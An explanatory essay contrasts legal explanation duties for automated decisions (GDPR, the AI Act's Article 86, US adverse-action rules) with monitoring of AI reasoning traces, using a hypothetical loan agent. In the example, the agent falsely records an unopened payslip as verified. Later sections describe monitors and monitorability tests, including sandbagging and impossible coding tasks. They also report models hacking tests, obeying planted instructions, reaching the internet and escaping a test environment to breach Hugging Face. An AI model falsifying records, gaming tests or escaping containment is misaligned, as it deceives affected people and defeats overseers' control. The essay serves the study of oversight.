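# Why a legal right to an explanation is not the same as monitoring an AI model's reasoning

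## Two questions about one AI decision

Banks, employers and public bodies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about individual people. Two practices aim to show what these systems are doing. In the legal one, an organisation explains a decision to the person concerned after making it, and EU law grants a right to such an explanation for certain decisions. In the other, which comes from AI safety research, developers and researchers read the text that a model generates while it works, looking for signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. People call both practices "explainability" or "transparency", so a rule about one can be mistaken for a rule about the other. The two need different information, as the example of a refused loan shows.

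In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a loan from an online lender that uses an AI agent to handle applications. An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools, such as opening files and writing to a database, as well as produce text. She declares an income of 2,000 euros a month and debt repayments of 1,000. The agent scores her application and refuses it, and the lender writes to tell her that she has too much debt for her income. This explanation is true, because her figures are correct and the agent refuses applications with those figures.

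Before refusing, though, the agent tried to open the payslip she had uploaded and couldn't. The lender's instructions require an income check before any decision. In the text it generated before deciding, the agent wrote that it could not open the payslip and would record it as verified anyway. It then did so, and the lender's database now contains a record of an income check that never took place.

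The applicant has one question about this and the people responsible for the system have another.

| | The applicant | The overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Why did you refuse me? | Is the system misbehaving? |
| Who asks | The affected person, meaning the individual whom the decision is about, who may never have used the system herself | Staff at the lender or at the model's developer, or a second model working for them |
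| When | After the decision | While the agent works, or in a later review of many cases |
| About what | The factors behind one outcome | The agent's conduct on the way to any outcome |
| What the answer is for | Understanding the refusal, contesting it, or doing better next time | Blocking an action, correcting a record, repairing or withdrawing the system |

The applicant's three purposes are the ones that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed for explanations of automated decisions. The lender's letter serves them reasonably well. She may also care that her file contains a false entry, but that entry is not why the agent refused her. If the payslip had opened, it would have confirmed her income and the agent would still have refused her.

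The letter is almost useless to the overseer. Suppose another applicant overstates his income, his payslip also fails to open, and the agent again records it as verified but this time approves the loan. He has no reason to ask for an explanation, so a system that explains decisions only on request would never reveal that the lender had relied on a figure nobody checked.

### How a model produces a reasoning trace

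The agent runs on a reasoning model. Any language model generates text in small units called tokens, often fragments of words, and computes each one from all the text before it, including the text it has just generated. A reasoning model generates working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its answer. The model then computes the answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can shape the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives the trace's length as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens and adds that the company's recent models can also reason between tool uses. The sentence about the payslip comes at such a point, after the failed attempt to open the file and before the entry in the database.

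Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a technical reason to treat this text as more than a running commentary. Nearly all leading models are built on the Transformer, which passes the computation for each token through a fixed stack of layers. It can carry a result from the later layers back to the earlier ones only by generating a token and reading it in again. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to run through the trace, which works as the model's memory for intermediate results.

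That argument applies to hard tasks. Writing "verified" in a database field is easy, and the agent could probably have done it without mentioning the payslip. If so, the sentence about the payslip is there because the model tends to write out its reasoning, which is a weaker guarantee than if it needed to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between this tendency and the need, and warn that even on hard tasks the incriminating part of the reasoning may not appear in the trace.

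Training also affects what a model's reasoning trace shows. Users could get older chat models to reason aloud by asking them to think step by step, but developers had trained all their output to look helpful and harmless. Korbak and colleagues write that developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding a good final answer, without grading the trace directly. The trace can therefore still contain an intention that training would have removed from the answer.

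### Raw traces and summaries

The raw trace is the text exactly as the model generated it. Most customers of the large AI companies never see one. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, customers instead get a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. On the newer models they get the summary only if they ask for it, and no setting returns the raw text. The response also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer sends back in the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. A lender could therefore store the complete trace of every loan decision without being able to read any of it.

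OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and offers an optional summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement. But anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that those who run its open-weight models can access the raw reasoning for analysis and safety research. It also says they should not show this reasoning to end users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal the operator's private instructions. It recommends showing a summary from a model that reviews the text and blocks harmful content.

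In the loan case, if the lender runs an open-weight model, its own staff can find the sentence about the payslip. If it rents a hosted model from one of these three companies, only the company can read the raw trace, and the lender has a summary at best. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, and perhaps they would preserve this one. But "reviewed income and debts, found the debt too high, declined" would be a fair summary of why the agent refused, even though it omits the sentence about the payslip, which is the only one the overseer needs.

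### Explanations made after the decision

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after a decision, of why it came out as it did. It usually takes one of two forms. One is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the decision up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced a well-known version called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the case's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The average output plus these contributions exactly equals the model's output for that case. Suppose the loan agent scores applications out of 100, accepts those that score at least 50, and gives the average applicant 60. This applicant loses 18 points for the share of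 her income that goes on debt and 2 for a short time in her job, and gains 4 for a verified payslip. Her score is 60 − 18 − 2 + 4 = 44, so the agent refuses her application.

A counterfactual explanation, as Wachter and colleagues define it, states which values led to a decision and which other values, with everything else held constant, would have led to a different one. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but several different changes may work, and a person can't always make the smallest one. If each percentage point of income that goes on debt lowers the applicant's score by 0.6 points, then cutting her repayments by 200 euros a month lowers that share from 50% to 40% and raises her score from 44 to 50. The lender can tell her that it would have accepted her if her repayments had been 200 euros a month lower.

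Explaining a credit decision is different from telling the applicant how to change it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of a conversational guide to AI explanations, describes an attribution chart for a single credit applicant and cautions that the chart explains the current score but does not predict the effect of a change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) similarly objects that attribution, now routine in credit decisions, tells the applicant why she counts as high risk but not which changes would be enough to change that.

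Neither form of explanation would expose the false entry, because both are based on the record as it stands. The attribution even includes 4 points for a verified payslip. That accurately describes how the agent scored the application, but the payslip was not verified. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals describe what a decision-maker believes, whether or not the belief matches reality.

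### Five terms, applied to the loan

An AI system has *explainability* if it can express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. This definition comes from the standards body ISO, and ITI (2022), a technology industry association, adopts it. The loan system meets the definition because the lender can name the debt and show how much it counted.

*Interpretability* has no settled meaning. ITI notes that people often use it as a synonym for explainability. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably, while NIST (2021), the US standards agency, argues that they name distinct requirements. Interpretability is more useful as a separate term for how well people can understand the way a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. The lender can find the counterfactual for every refusal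 by changing the debt figure and watching the score, without knowing how the model works inside.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated account matches the factors and steps that actually produced the output. Barez and colleagues divide it into four requirements. The steps in the account must affect the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on those steps and not on an ulterior motive. The account must include everything that was critical in causing the conclusion. The reasoning should also be sound, but they relax this requirement because a model can reason badly, and a faithful account would then have to show the bad reasoning.

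The reason in the lender's letter does well on this measure. If everything except the debt is set to the average, the score is 42, which is still a refusal. Researchers call this a test of sufficiency, meaning whether the stated factors support the result on their own. If only the debt is set to the average, the score is 62, which is an acceptance. This is a test of comprehensiveness, meaning whether the result weakens without the stated factors. The two tests agree about this loan, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these kinds of test can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so whether an explanation counts as faithful depends partly on which test is used.

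The letter leaves out the payslip, but that does not make it unfaithful, because the unopened payslip did not cause the refusal. Omissions are harder to judge in a reasoning trace, where a reader may expect to find everything that mattered. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace that omits an influence on the answer may be incomplete, as any compressed account is, without being false about the rest.

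*Legibility* is whether a human can read and follow a trace, faithful or not. The agent's sentence about the payslip is legible because it is in plain language. If the agent had written the same content in a private shorthand, the trace could have been just as faithful, but a human could not have read it. A clearly written trace that left out the payslip would also be legible, but its reader would miss the false entry.

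A monitor is a person or a second model that reads an agent's traces, actions or outputs and flags suspected misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and stresses that it depends on both the monitor's skill and how easy the agent is to read. It also depends on what the monitor can see. Here the property is whether the agent falsified a record. No monitor could tell from the refusal letter alone. A careful monitor might be able to tell from a log of the agent's actions, since a failed attempt to open a file followed by the entry "verified" looks suspicious, although a software fault could leave the same pattern. Even a simple monitor could flag the case from the raw trace, and the lender would then have strong evidence that the false entry was deliberate.

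## What explanation laws require

An explanation duty legally requires an organisation to give an affected person reasons for, or information about, a decision it made with an automated system. Two EU laws could impose this duty on the online lender. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. If the lender operated in the United States, it would owe the applicant reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it.

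| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | ECOA and Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A decision that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with effects of the same kind, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditor refuses credit or takes other adverse action, with or without AI |
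| Who owes it | The controller, which decides why and how to process the data | The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority | The creditor |
| Who receives it | The person whose data the controller processes | The affected person | The applicant |
| Content | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | What part the AI system played in reaching the decision, and the decision's main elements | The specific principal reasons |
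| Form | Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in plain language | "Clear and meaningful" | Normally a written statement |
| Timing | General information around the time the controller obtains the data; an answer to a request normally within one month | No deadline in the article | Normally a notice within 30 days of a completed application |
| Remedy | Complaint to a data protection authority, court action, compensation | Complaint to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 | Lawsuit for damages, action by regulators |

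### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the rule clearly covers the loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least allow the applicant to have a member of staff intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

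The duty to explain comes from a different article, Article 15(1)(h). People can ask an organisation whether it makes automated decisions about them, and if it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same kind of information without being asked. None of these articles uses the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to one.

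The word "solely" also left room for evasion. A scoring company could claim that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision, while the bank might not know how the number was calculated. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a case about a German credit-scoring agency. It held that calculating a score automatically is itself an automated decision, for which the scoring agency owes the explanation, if another business draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

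### A refused phone contract

Fourteen months later, the same court settled what such an explanation has to contain. The case, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to disclose meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment.

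The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused to act because it thought the company had done enough.

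CK then took the city to Vienna's Administrative Court, which found strong signs that the company had told her something untrue. The score it had given her indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment used against her was that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court considered this the minimum anyone would need to verify the company's account, and asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled CK to it.

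### What the company had to explain

The Court of Justice of the EU started with the wording of Article 15(1)(h). The word for "meaningful" emphasises usefulness or relevance in some language versions and importance in others, and the Court treated these senses as complementary. It also read "logic" broadly, noting that the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The wording therefore covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which an automated system used personal data to reach a particular result.

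Article 12(1) requires the information to be concise and intelligible. The right to an explanation is also meant to help people contest decisions, which they cannot do properly without knowing why a system decided against them. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) confers "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism worked and its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

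A company can fail this test by disclosing too much. The Court held that a complex mathematical formula by itself does not satisfy the duty, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court did not forbid companies to disclose a formula, but the formula on the expert's list would not have been an explanation. Even if the system is complicated, the company must tell the person enough to understand which of her personal data the system used.

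For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a statement would be a counterfactual explanation, like the one the lender could give about lower repayments, though the Court did not call it that. The Court left the Vienna court to judge whether the statement would be transparent and intelligible enough.

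The Court also addressed the contradiction between CK's score and the refusal. If the company had never given her the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could obtain it through her general right of access to her personal data, which covers data a company generates about her. The company would also have to explain how it arrived at the result it had actually used, and explaining a different calculation would not be enough.

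This is a requirement of faithfulness, in the sense introduced earlier, but the person has few ways to enforce it. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it pointed to the general right of access for checking whether personal data are correct. That right lets CK see that a company has recorded the wrong address, but it does not let her rerun the calculation to check whether the company's account of it is true.

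### When the explanation contains a trade secret

A company cannot use trade secrets, Dun & Bradstreet's original defence, to refuse all information. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that the right to data protection is not absolute and that an explanation may reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data. When a company claims this, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. Citing *SCHUFA*, the Court held this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide in advance how the interests balance in each case.

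An official may therefore see more of a system than the affected person does. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their tasks under Article 58 of the GDPR. An official could obtain a reasoning trace by either route, but only after someone had made a request or a complaint, or the authority had opened an investigation. In a trade secrets dispute, the official would read the material to decide what the applicant may see, not to look for signs that the system had falsified a record.

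### Would the raw trace satisfy the duty?

The case concerned a credit score, and the Court did not discuss reasoning traces. But one can infer from its test that a lender that answered the applicant's request with the raw trace would probably not satisfy Article 15(1)(h). A long trace may contain abandoned ideas, technical details of tool calls and repeated attempts at the same step, and it is at least as hard to follow as the detailed description of every step that the Court found insufficient.

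A raw trace might also leave out what she needs. The explanation must describe how the system actually used her data, but a model can reach a result without writing out the factors that produced it, or can write out misleading reasoning. If the loan agent's trace recorded only "score 44, below threshold, refuse", it would be short and readable, but she would learn almost nothing from it about the role of her debt.

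A brief, clear trace might partly satisfy a lender's duty to explain its decision. If the lender attached a trace to a good letter, the letter would satisfy the duty. Even if a trace is a poor explanation, the applicant may be able to obtain it. Her general right of access covers personal data, including data that the lender generates about her, so she could argue that she is entitled to the parts of a trace that discuss her income and debts, subject to trade secrets and the rights of others. This argument is untested, and it would be harder to apply if the lender held only an encrypted copy that it could not read. She would also need to know that the trace existed.

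### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure (point 2). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes Annex III as covering fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. Credit scoring is on the list, so the lender's agent would normally be covered.

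The third paragraph of Article 86 greatly narrows this right, which applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, concludes in a footnote to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 will not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The agent refused the loan without human involvement, so the applicant already has this right under the GDPR and Article 86 adds nothing.

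Article 86 matters more where a human makes the decision with advice from an AI system. Suppose the agent only recommended a refusal, and an employee read the file, considered other material and then decided. The decision would no longer be based solely on automated processing, so the applicant would have to rely on Article 86. But *SCHUFA* narrows this category too, because a score counts as an automated decision in its own right if the decision-maker draws strongly on it. That leaves Article 86 with cases where the system's output influenced a human who still exercised real judgment. Those may be common in recruitment or public administration, but the article adds little for someone whose application was refused automatically.

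BEUC treats the two laws as complementary and argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should guide the reading of Article 86, since the judgment defines a right to explanation by its purpose. On this view, an explanation must enable people to use their other rights, above all the right under Article 85 to complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. BEUC also cites *Ligue des droits humains* (C-333/22), in which the Court of Justice held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

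BEUC infers that an explanation should help people notice breaches of the AI Act itself, such as missing human oversight, biased data or a poorly validated system. It wants EU guidelines that would have deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Deployers that refused to explain a decision would have to give reasons within a short, fixed period. A consumer could then ask for an explanation first and complain if it suggested a breach.

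This would bring explanations closer to what an overseer needs, but the wording of Article 86 gives it limited support. "The main elements of the decision taken" most naturally means the considerations behind the outcome, and a deployer could describe those accurately without reviewing its own compliance. BEUC itself wants the EU to consider new legislation if guidelines prove insufficient. Even with guidelines, a lender could tell an applicant about a fault in its system only if it had found the fault, and an explanation prepared from the loan file would not reveal the false entry.

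### What the reforms of 2026 changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending several digital laws in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI is now law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which classify high-risk systems, set requirements for them and define the obligations of providers and deployers. For systems listed in Annex III, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

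Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections. The version published by the AI Act Service Desk, which incorporates amendments up to 27 July 2026, shows no change to the article. The right to an explanation has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, has been postponed until December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can claim an explanation before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators did not postpone Article 86 when they postponed other sections. One point in favour of the applicant's reading is that it gives Article 86 some effect during the delay. But Article 6 also exempts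 some of the listed systems, and until it applies, nobody can say exactly which deployers owe an explanation.

The delay also weakens the right by postponing Article 26(11), which requires deployers of high-risk Annex III systems to tell people when those systems make or help make decisions about them. Until December 2027, a person may therefore have a right to an explanation under the AI Act but no right under the Act to be told that a system was involved.

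The Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped the idea early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that seemed to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged.

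The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The GDPR changes described in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a November summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, could still affect explanations indirectly. Organisations could more easily treat an access request as excessive if they could show an abusive intention behind it, and they would have lighter duties to provide information in low-risk situations. As of November 2026, these changes are not law and Article 22 keeps its original wording. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

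### Adverse-action notices in the United States

US law reaches a similar result in credit cases, whether a machine or a person made the decision. A creditor that refuses an application must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. The standard notice in Plainstamp's *CFPB Circular 2023-03*, a compliance reference page, gives her 60 days to ask and the creditor 30 days to answer. Under Regulation B, saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

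The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. In the first, from 2022, it told creditors that they could not excuse a breach by claiming that their technology was too complicated, opaque or new, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of reasons for creditors to tick. The CFPB advised that a creditor may not rely on the checklist when the reasons listed do not accurately and specifically identify why it refused credit. In one of the circular's examples, cited by BH Law PLLC, an AI system refuses an applicant because of her profession, and "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a specific enough reason.

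Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes the Bureau's decision not to enforce or rely on them during its review.

The duty still applies because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, points out that guidance never had the force of law and that the Bureau did not claim to have found fault with any particular document. A court could still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive. The Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, which is separate from the circulars, still requires that the stated reasons accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored. Creditors no longer have a clear statement from the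 regulator about AI, and they may reasonably expect less enforcement from it.

### A lawful explanation of the loan refusal

In the loan case, the lender could comply with the GDPR by telling the applicant three things: it used her declared income, debt repayments, time in her job and the status of her payslip; the share of her income spent on debt counted most against her; and it would have accepted her if her repayments had been 200 euros a month lower. All of this describes how the agent scored her. She can use it to decide whether to reduce her debt, correct a wrong figure or contest the refusal.

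She could object on the basis of the phrase "actually applied". The lender's procedure included an income check that the agent skipped, so an explanation of the procedure actually applied should arguably mention that. If the lender wrote that it had verified her income from her payslip, the statement would be false and the explanation defective. But the lender does not need to write that, because the payslip entry only raised her score. A concise letter can focus on the debt and still give a correct counterfactual and the correct reason for the refusal.

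If Article 86 applied, the lender would have to state that an AI agent assessed the application and made the decision, and give the main elements of the decision, which again means the debt. In the United States, the lender could tick "excessive obligations in relation to income" on the sample form, and in this case the reason would be accurate. The form also lists "unable to verify income". If the agent had refused her because it could not open the payslip, the lender should have given that reason, and the notice would have revealed the problem. The problem stays hidden because the agent carried on as if the check had succeeded.

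The applicant who overstated his income and received a loan would learn even less. The lender took no adverse action against him, so it owes him no reasons under US law, and he would struggle to claim under Article 86 that the approval had harmed him. He could ask for information under the GDPR, but that might draw attention to his overstated income.

The woman could also request a copy of her personal data, which would include an entry stating that the lender had verified her payslip. The entry would look right to her because she did upload a payslip and her income was correct. Her best chance of discovering that the entry was false, more or less by accident, is the right to have a human intervene. An employee who reopened her file might try to open the payslip and find that it would not load, but might equally look at the debt figures, agree with the refusal and close the file.

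## How reasoning traces are monitored and how monitorability is measured

The lender could have found the false payslip entry without waiting for an applicant to ask about it, by having a second model read the loan agent's traces and look for this kind of conduct. OpenAI already monitors its own agents this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with its Astra model in September, describes monitors that cover all of Astra's work with software tools, inside the company and for customers.

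### What a monitor does

The developer first decides what the monitor can read. Suppose every monitor receives the loan application. A trace-only monitor also receives the agent's working text, but not the database entry. An action-only monitor receives the database entry, the refusal letter and the record of the failed attempt to open the payslip. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses for Astra, receives all of this.

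The monitor also has to be told what to look for. Researchers have mostly used ordinary language models as monitors, often weaker ones than the agent, and given them written instructions. A monitor would probably catch the payslip entry if asked whether the agent recorded a check it had not done, but probably would not if asked, reading the same trace, whether the agent discriminated against the applicant.

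A monitor's output can be a yes or no, or a grade. OpenAI's monitor gives each case a category and a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission or switching off a monitoring system. Level 4 means the conduct is also part of a broader harmful plan. OpenAI reports that level 4 has come up only in false alarms and in artificial tests of the monitor.

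Korbak and colleagues write that when a monitor flags a problem, the system can block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. To block the false entry, the lender's monitor would have to finish reading the trace before the agent wrote to the database. A later review would be easier to arrange, but by then the lender might have paid out a loan based on an unchecked income.

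According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring system works in layers. Activation probes, which look for patterns in the model's internal activity rather than its text, screen first. Reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to alert a person. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

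### Reading the records after an incident

Investigators can also read traces long after the event. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

A log of actions alone might not show why agents acted as they did. Suppose investigators could not tell from the log whether agents wanted to steal a test's answers or learn how its scoring program worked. The right repair would depend on the motive, since hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were looking for the scoring program. The agents' reasoning traces might settle the question, but any motive investigators infer from the traces is only as reliable as the reasoning recorded there.

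OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what it had missed.

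### Why misbehaviour shows up in traces

Reasoning traces can be informative because hard tasks may require written steps and because models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. The need for written steps matters most for the most serious risks. Korbak and colleagues argue that a sophisticated cyberattack, or a model's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control, would probably take long planning, and that today's models can't do such planning without writing. People can usually follow what models write because models learn from human text and still use words in roughly the ordinary way.

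Some of the more striking findings from reasoning traces exist because models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models have generated "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after falling for a planted instruction. Nobody knows how many of these cases came from that tendency and how many occurred because the model had to write out its reasoning to complete the task.

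A trace with nothing suspicious in it is some evidence that the agent behaved well if the task requires long written reasoning, but only weak evidence if the agent could have misbehaved without writing anything. The false payslip entry took no planning, so the lender could learn very little from a trace that doesn't mention the payslip problem, though it could learn a good deal from one that does.

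### Three ways to test a monitor

To measure how well monitoring works, researchers need cases in which they already know what the agent did. Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments in total, for *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 announcement. Each evaluation covers one specified property of the agent's behaviour.

An *intervention* test changes one thing in the agent's input. For example, researchers add a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor has indicated answer D, then run the agent many times with and without the line. If the agent chooses D more often with the line, the hint had an effect, and the monitor has to judge whether the hint influenced a given answer. The researchers tell the monitor that every run included the hint, even when it didn't, so that the monitor's instructions are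 the same in both cases. In a more realistic version, they add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.

*Process* tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. In one problem, the model must calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three routes, which use the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, and time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. A model that gets the speed right has almost certainly taken one of these routes, and the monitor has to find it in the trace. The method would fail if a model discovered a route that the experts did not know.

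In an *outcome-property* test, researchers can tell from the result alone what the model did. They set a programming task that nobody can complete honestly, for instance because it demands an impossible running time. If the model's program passes the checks anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should have predicted this. The lender could build such a test by uploading payslip files that don't open, so that any "verified" entry would be false.

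### How the score works

Guan and colleagues score the results with a metric called g-mean². It multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of good cases that it leaves alone. The researchers score a monitor by multiplying the two rates. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. The product penalizes failures more than its square root, the geometric mean, would.

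They chose this metric because models misbehave at different rates. The score on F1, a common alternative, changes when bad cases become rarer, even if the monitor is just as good at recognising them, so F1 can't fairly compare a model that often cheats with one that rarely does.

Process tests use only the true-positive rate, because a model that gets a wrong answer may still have used a correct method and made an arithmetic error. Intervention tests need a larger adjustment. Suppose the model picks D in 25% of runs without the hint and in 85% with it. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or about 71%, of the D answers in the runs with the hint. Because nobody can tell which ones, the researchers give the monitor a true-positive score of 1 if it flags at least 71% of these answers. If it flags only 60%, it scores 0.60/0.71, or about 0.85.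 They multiply this score by the geometric mean of the true-negative rates with and without the hint, so that a monitor can't offset poor performance in one group with good performance in the other.

This is a lenient standard. In the paper's example, the model follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so the hint causes 80/85, or 94%, of the D answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers caused by the hint and still get a perfect score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) addresses the same difficulty. We can't observe whether an answer would have been different without the hint, because that run never happened. The observed results can only set lower and upper limits on how often the answer would have changed, and the study's metric uses both.

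Chance can also distort the score. In an OpenAI test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, a model appeared to become less monitorable late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced this to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging, and the score was based on questions that it happened to get wrong more often in the runs with the intervention. They now use 60% of the runs to choose questions with a clear effect and calculate the score from the other 40%. Too few questions qualified late in training under this method, so the misleading results disappeared. Their April 2026 release also made most of the test datasets public so that other developers could report results.

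Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, offer a simpler measure that doesn't require known misbehaviour. A language model grades each trace for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They present it as a way to track the effect of design decisions, not as a replacement for tests against models that try to evade monitoring. It would also miss the problem in the loan case if the output were the refusal, because a trace that set out the debt calculation in full would have excellent coverage even if it never mentioned the payslip.

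### From a high score to thousands of false alarms

A lender can't use g-mean² alone to predict how many alarms to expect, because the score ignores how common misbehaviour is. A monitor with a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a true-negative rate of 0.99 scores 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, which looks very good. If it reads a million traces, of which 100 are bad, it will correctly flag about 90 and falsely flag about 10,000.

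| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad traces | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 good traces | 9,999 | 989,901 |

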